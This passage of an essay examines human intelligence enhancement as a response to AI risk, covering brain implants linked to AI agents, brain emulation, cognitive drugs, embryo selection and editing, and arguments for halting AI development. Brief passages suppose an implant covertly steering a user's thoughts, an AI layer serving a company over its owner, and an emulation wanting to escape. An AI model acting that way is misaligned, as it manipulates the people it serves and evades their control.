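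These objections are strong against an implant that only transfers information faster, but weaker against one that improves a particular mental ability. Bostrom himself described an experiment in which an implant in rats' brains strengthened the signals for a learned memory, and the rats did better than they normally could. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a similar method in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They recorded the activity that accompanied correct answers, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent.

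These patients often had poor memories to begin with, and remembering a picture for a minute or so is very different from learning medicine. But the result shows that an implant can improve a mental function without carrying more data in or out of the brain. A person who could hold twice as many facts in mind at once might reason better even if she read and typed no faster.

Implants could also bring an idea to mind at the right moment. A doctor can use a search engine to look up any disease she thinks of, but not a rare one that never occurs to her. An implant could recognise the symptoms and make the name come to mind, which a screen can't easily do. But software would then be choosing some of her thoughts, and she might not be able to tell which. She can doubt advice on a screen because she can see that it comes from outside.

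### Who is acting in a merged system?

In October 2026, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours with one speech-trial participant and connected his implant to an agent based on Grok, the AI model from another of Musk's companies. A user thinks "Hey Neuralink" and the agent performs a task, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company has published no detailed figures on how reliably this works.

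A brain implant that lets someone who can't move or speak direct an AI agent could restore a great deal of their independence. But the agent would be no more a tool than if the person had typed the request, because changing how someone gives instructions doesn't affect how much the AI decides for itself.

One way to judge whether a merged system is still the person is to ask what the machine part contributes. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always carries it and trusts it without question. By the same reasoning, an implant that stores facts could be part of its owner's mind, and so could a phone. Unlike an AI agent, though, the notebook holds only what Otto wrote in it and can't revise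 its contents or make plans without him.

Suppose a lawyer whose brain is merged with an AI prepares a case, and her own brain does 1 per cent of the work. She could still be the author in an important sense if she chose the aim, understands the main argument and can drop it. If she learns what she has argued only afterwards, the AI has replaced her at work and she merely feels involved. The percentage doesn't settle the question, since a chief executive also does a tiny share of her company's work. Her authorship depends on whether she can notice that something is wrong and stop it, which becomes difficult if the AI also influences what she notices.

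Musk thinks people might serve as a "source of will". In his view, the limbic system, an old part of the brain that produces desires, directs the much more intelligent cortex. The cortex could then direct a still more intelligent layer of computers. The comparison is attractive because it suggests that a more intelligent system can serve a less intelligent one. But a person's cortex dies with the rest of the body, and no company can update it or sell its attention to advertisers. An AI layer might serve its owner only as long as that suited the company running it.

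Altman's hope that humans and machines will form one team has the same problem. Connecting a person's brain to a machine doesn't give them the same goals. Engineers would still have to build the machine to serve the person, and if they knew how to do that reliably, they could do it without an implant.

### Copying the whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy a brain into software. In a 2008 technical roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described how engineers might scan a brain in fine detail, convert the images into a model of its neurons and connections, and run the model on a powerful computer. If the copy were good enough, it would think and behave like the original person. The scan would probably destroy the brain, because current methods require cutting it into very thin slices.

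Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, has advanced a long way but is still far from mapping a whole human brain. In 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Another team mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex that year, and the images filled 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it at that rate would produce about 1.7 trillion gigabytes.

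A map of connections also leaves out much of what a working brain does. It shows where two neurons meet but gives only indirect evidence of how strongly one affects the other, and it doesn't show how the connections change as the animal learns. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of a small worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody has yet turned it into software that reproduces everything the worm does. Work on the fly is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons make it start feeding when it tastes sugar.

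Whether a human emulation counts as an enhanced person or a new kind of AI depends partly on why one is asking. It would have the memories, attachments and fears of the person it came from. Vinge's locked-house analogy, a doubtful guide to machines in general, fits an emulation quite well, because an emulation would want to get out. People might also trust an emulation more than an AI whose goals came from training, though it would inherit the "bloody baggage" that worried Vinge's friend.

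In other ways, an emulation would be like any other program. A company could run 1,000 copies of one good accountant, speed them up, edit them or delete them. Bostrom also worried that, before emulation works, research on it might teach engineers enough about the brain to build AI that borrows some of its methods but has no human character. Funding this form of enhancement could then make the stopping condition harder to meet.

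A law that limits computing power would apply to brain emulations whether or not they count as AI. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain's spiking neurons in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model would let such an emulation think up to 100 times faster than a person. If a faithful copy had to include more of the neurons' electrical detail, it would need about 10²² operations per second by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, and the cap would limit it to a hundredth of human speed.

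## Biological enhancement of human intelligence

A cap on computing power would restrict brain emulations, but not people who became more intelligent through drugs or genetic changes.

Healthy people can already take drugs to help them concentrate, but the benefits are small. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of three prescription drugs in adults who weren't short of sleep. Compared with a placebo, modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no measurable effect. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention, improving each by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Its overall gain would be about three points on an IQ scale, but participants took the tests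 in a laboratory while the drug was active, so the results don't show a lasting rise in intelligence. Repantis (2010) had already found that people expect more from modafinil and methylphenidate than controlled trials show, and *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection can't help anyone alive today, but its effects would last a lifetime. A couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors collect eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. A typical cycle produces about five usable embryos. Technicians take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA at many points. Software calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up many small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with the trait in a large study. The doctor transfers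 the embryo with the highest score to the womb. The procedure doesn't alter the embryo's genes, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is roughly

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because the scores of one couple's embryos have half the variance of scores in the whole population. The factor i(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

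Suppose a couple has ten embryos and the score has an R² of 0.05. The square root of half of 0.05 is 0.158. Multiplying by 15 gives 2.37 IQ points, and multiplying that by 1.54 gives a gain of about 3.6 points. With 100 embryos the gain would be only about 6 points. Better prediction helps more, since quadrupling R² doubles the gain.

These figures are too high if R² comes from a study of unrelated people. As Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains, a score can predict well among unrelated people partly because it picks up differences in their ancestry or upbringing. Parents with certain genes may, for example, read to their children more. This doesn't help in choosing between embryos that would have the same parents. If the score's R² is half as large within families, the gain from ten embryos falls from 3.6 to 2.6 points.

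### From 3 points to 11.5

Published estimates of the gain from ten embryos differ almost fourfold, mostly because their authors assume different values of R².

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, calculated average gains of 4.2 IQ points for choosing the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten and 18.8 for the best of a hundred. The formula gives 11.5 points for ten embryos only if R² is 0.5, ten times the value in the example. No score came close to that in 2014, and none does now. Even assuming an R² that high, they thought selection alone would probably not have a drastic impact over the next 50 years.

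Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, instead used a real polygenic score, which predicted 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They then paired the men's genomes at random, simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs, and picked the embryo with the highest score from each pair. The average gain was about 3 IQ points, or 2.5 with the more typical five embryos.

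A couple can't count on getting the average gain. If the chosen child gains 2.5 points, and siblings' IQs have a correlation of about 0.5, the child will have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 without selection. Karavani and colleagues also looked at height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The genetic score for height was far more accurate than the one for IQ, but the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

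Companies now claim larger gains. According to a reader's comment in the online magazine Aporia, the website of Herasight, which sells embryo scores, has a calculator that shows a gain of about seven IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, that gain requires an R² of about 0.18 within families, four times what Karavani and colleagues measured in unrelated men.

The claim depends on how much of the variation in IQ such scores could ever predict. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, took a ceiling of 33 per cent from studies of common genetic variants, which gives at most about nine points from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique in the newsletter The Infinitesimal, simulates the same choice with a within-family heritability of 14 per cent, at which even a perfect polygenic score would gain only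 about six points. Part of the gap between six and seven points could come from the IQ tests, because short tests are unreliable and correcting for this raises the R².

Testing the children can't yet settle the question, because most of those born after this kind of selection are too young. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. Professional societies have warned that the screening isn't ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026).

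Most parents don't simply take the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, because they also care about other traits, as Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight explains in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*. A couple who give equal weight to IQ and to an unrelated trait, such as a low risk of diabetes, can expect a gain of about 2.6 IQ points, instead of 3.6 if they select for IQ alone. Genes that go with higher IQ also go with higher risks of anorexia and autism, as Carmi Lab points out.

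Small average gains could still matter if very many people had them. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 3.6 points, the number of people above 145 would slightly more than double. But only about one birth in 40 in the United States follows IVF. If all those parents chose from ten embryos and no one else did, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 3 per cent.

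### Many generations in a laboratory

Selection becomes much more powerful if laboratories can repeat it over several generations. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes doing this in a fraction of the time a person takes to mature. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. They would implant an embryo only after the last round.

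Shulman and Bostrom estimate gains of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and up to 130 after ten rounds. These figures again assume excellent prediction. At 3.6 points a round, five rounds would add about 18 points.

The score would probably also become less accurate with each round. Most of the DNA markers in a score only lie close to the stretches of DNA that affect the brain, and people usually inherit the two together. Every new generation separates some of these pairs. After enough rounds, the embryos would also have combinations of genes that no living person has, and nobody would know whether the genes' effects would still add together. Forecasts of people with an IQ of 300 assume that they would. An IQ of 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above the average, and no test could measure it.

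The method also needs eggs and sperm that biologists can't yet make reliably for humans. In 2016 a Japanese team grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory and produced healthy pups. In 2025 a group in Oregon used a different technique to make 82 eggs from human skin cells. After fertilisation, about 9 per cent developed into six-day embryos, but these had abnormal chromosomes. Repeated selection would need many healthy embryos in every round, and an undetected fault in the first round could reach the child.

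Embryo editing would change genes directly instead of waiting for a good combination. Suppose a laboratory edits 100 markers, each associated with an extra 0.2 IQ points. If every marker caused the difference itself, the edits would add 20 points. If only one in four does, they would add five points, and the other 75 edits would bring risk without benefit. Selection avoids this problem because an embryo inherits the marker together with the nearby DNA that contains the actual cause.

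Editing a single gene in an embryo is already risky. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020, researchers at Columbia University reported that cutting a gene in human embryos often made them lose all or part of a chromosome. Newer methods change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, but nobody has shown that they can safely make hundreds of changes in an embryo.

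The law treats embryo selection and embryo editing differently. Parents in the United States may select embryos for predicted IQ, and one company there offered selection for cognitive ability, education and household income, according to USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*. British law allowed screening only to avoid serious disease when Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported on the 2019 study. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none of the 96 expressly permitted it.

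### A child born in 2028

Even a perfect method of embryo selection would be slow. A girl born in 2028 who becomes a scientist may not lead her own research until the mid-2050s.

That is much too late if the faster forecasts are right. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively expected the first general AI system in October 2032, when the girl would be about four.

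Slower forecasts put AGI near the start of her career. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from people with a strong forecasting record. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. They also use a demanding definition, under which AGI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly mental job. The institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

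A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that human intelligence will lag behind at the most critical time if AGI arrives within 15 years. The commenter says the post had already argued that speeding up enhancement by ten years would still reduce the risk if AGI were 40 or 50 years away. Both points are reasonable, but they assume different arrival dates for AGI. Repeated selection would take even longer. If laboratories could make safe human eggs by 2040 and needed three years for five rounds of selection, the first children would be born around 2044 and turn 25 in 2069.

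Enhancing adults would avoid the wait. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists a 2023 analysis arguing that gene editing in an adult brain could significantly raise intelligence. The treatment would have to safely reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons. It might also have little effect, because many of the relevant genes may act mostly while the brain is growing.

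### Halting AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to stop AI development before enhancing anyone. They want enhanced researchers to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. Those researchers could then build a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares see the halt as a way to gain time, not as a way to keep AI below human level for good.

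In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (*If Anyone Builds It*), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is solvable, but that people aren't yet intelligent enough to know when they have solved it. Alchemists, for example, were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Their mistakes didn't endanger humanity, so chemists could learn from them, but a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and they hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice when they were fooling themselves.

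Einstein also spent much of the last 30 years of his life on a unified theory of physics that didn't work. High intelligence doesn't seem to protect people well from this kind of error. In 2013, Keith Stanovich and his colleagues reviewed experiments and found that the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side had little relation to intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why researchers need to be more intelligent than Einstein. Perhaps the tendency does weaken far above the normal range of intelligence, but nobody has evidence from that range.

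Their second reason is that humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and other people can often tell who is kind. Beren (2025) disagrees in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, but he is writing about a successor species with IQs that might reach 300 or more, while Yudkowsky and Soares want modest and gradual enhancement. A researcher with an IQ of 160 is still in the range that people know, but nobody could be confident that ordinary human motives would survive at 300. Engineers also can't pause, copy or retrain a person as they can an AI.

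Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan can't run alongside AI development, because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades and would lose a race against companies that ignore safety. They accept that a narrow AI for biotechnology might speed up the work, so tool AI has a place in the plan. But the halt on AI development might have to last into the 2060s or later, because the first enhanced children would need time to grow up, and it would have to hold while computers and training methods improved. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and they would accept a halt without it.

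Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on intelligence amplification, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that enhancement would lower the risk of human extinction from AGI. One of his arguments is the reversal test, which Bostrom helped develop. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible, then making people more intelligent would probably reduce it.

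The first step isn't obvious, because lower intelligence might well have reduced this particular risk. People who couldn't do advanced mathematics couldn't have built AGI. His other arguments are more convincing. He thinks good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, just as anyone with a knife can cut a patient but only a trained surgeon can help. Greater intelligence would then favour safety, especially if people have only one chance to get AGI right.

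Benson-Tilsen also argues that millions of geniuses curing diseases would leave less reason to build AGI. That might well satisfy patients, but a company might still want AGI because it can copy a successful AI a million times in a day, whereas a genius takes more than 20 years to grow up and may prefer to work for someone else.

His argument concerns large gains, such as 30 or 50 IQ points. Selecting once among ten embryos adds perhaps three to seven points, so most of the benefits he describes depend on methods that don't exist yet. The LessWrong post *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues for aiming high from the start, because the hard part is finding any method that raises general intelligence, and a method that raises it a little can probably be developed further. Repeated selection fits this argument, since it uses the same scores as ordinary selection.

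### Elites, consent and eugenics

IVF is expensive and many health systems restrict it, which could be enough to create the "rather sinister elite" that Vinge mentioned in 1993. Making treatment free wouldn't remove the inequality, because polygenic scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, who could gain less from the same treatment.

Benson-Tilsen answers that enhancement should be open to everyone, so that the majority also becomes better able to restrain people who misuse their abilities. He thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible and morally fraught. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine a selected team, which should be visibly altruistic and work in a carefully designed institution. They accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. The two approaches are hard to combine because a government that wants a trustworthy team has to choose its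 members, but it can't choose who becomes a genius or what they work on if it offers enhancement to everyone.

Children can't consent to being selected or edited as embryos. For selection, supporters can reply that a selected child would otherwise not exist, and that no child agrees to its genes anyway. The reply is weaker for editing, because an editing error can harm a child who would otherwise have been healthy, and that child may pass the error on. The reply also doesn't address the expectations placed on the child. A girl whose parents chose her to help save the world from AI may want a different career, and the people running a programme that depended on her would have a strong motive to pressure her.

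The oldest objection to enhancement is its link to eugenics. In the early twentieth century, governments sterilised people they considered unfit, and eugenic ideas contributed to mass murder. *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, places today's embryo-screening companies in that tradition. The usual reply is that parents now choose freely. The philosopher Julian Savulescu even argues that parents are morally obliged to select the best children they can.

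Freedom of choice is a real difference, but social pressure can limit it. If most children at a school had been selected, a couple who refused might feel that they were failing their own child. The reply also applies better to private choices than to a plan to raise national intelligence for a public purpose. A state that paid for selection to produce AI researchers would be deciding which kinds of people it wanted more of, even if it forced nobody.

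### Wiser, or only faster

Smarter people might build AGI sooner. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which sets out the case against his own view. He distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up existing methods at great expense, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement would speed up Blue research more, since that depends less on money than on difficult ideas.

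Regulation might not keep up. Explaining a danger to voters and negotiating laws takes time and patience more than brilliance, and most of the people who must be persuaded are already alive and wouldn't be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares this to tax evasion, where evaders can become too skilled for enforcers. He adds that well-funded AI companies could recruit many of the enhanced people, and that a government might rush to build AGI if a rival were enhancing its people without sharing the technology.

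In the first essay, he replies that wisdom and good judgement are themselves difficult mental work, so he expects intelligence to help with them. He adds that more intelligent researchers might see the danger sooner, just as someone who understands exponential growth will worry about an epidemic after the first thousand cases. He also argues that today's AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings against AGI if nearly all the people who were obviously cleverer than them gave such warnings.

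Many very intelligent people already understand the warnings about AI and work on it anyway. Some think they can make it safe, and others think that someone worse will build it if they don't. A higher IQ wouldn't remove either reason, and it might make people more confident that they could manage the risk. Enhancement therefore seems likely to help most if AGI development has already been halted, because talented people then couldn't earn a fortune from it.

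Enhancement could also make the halt harder to enforce. Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation, so inspectors can't find it by looking for large data centres. If an enhanced theorist discovered how to train a general AI on 1,000 chips instead of 100,000, inspectors would have to find every group that owned at least 1,000 chips.
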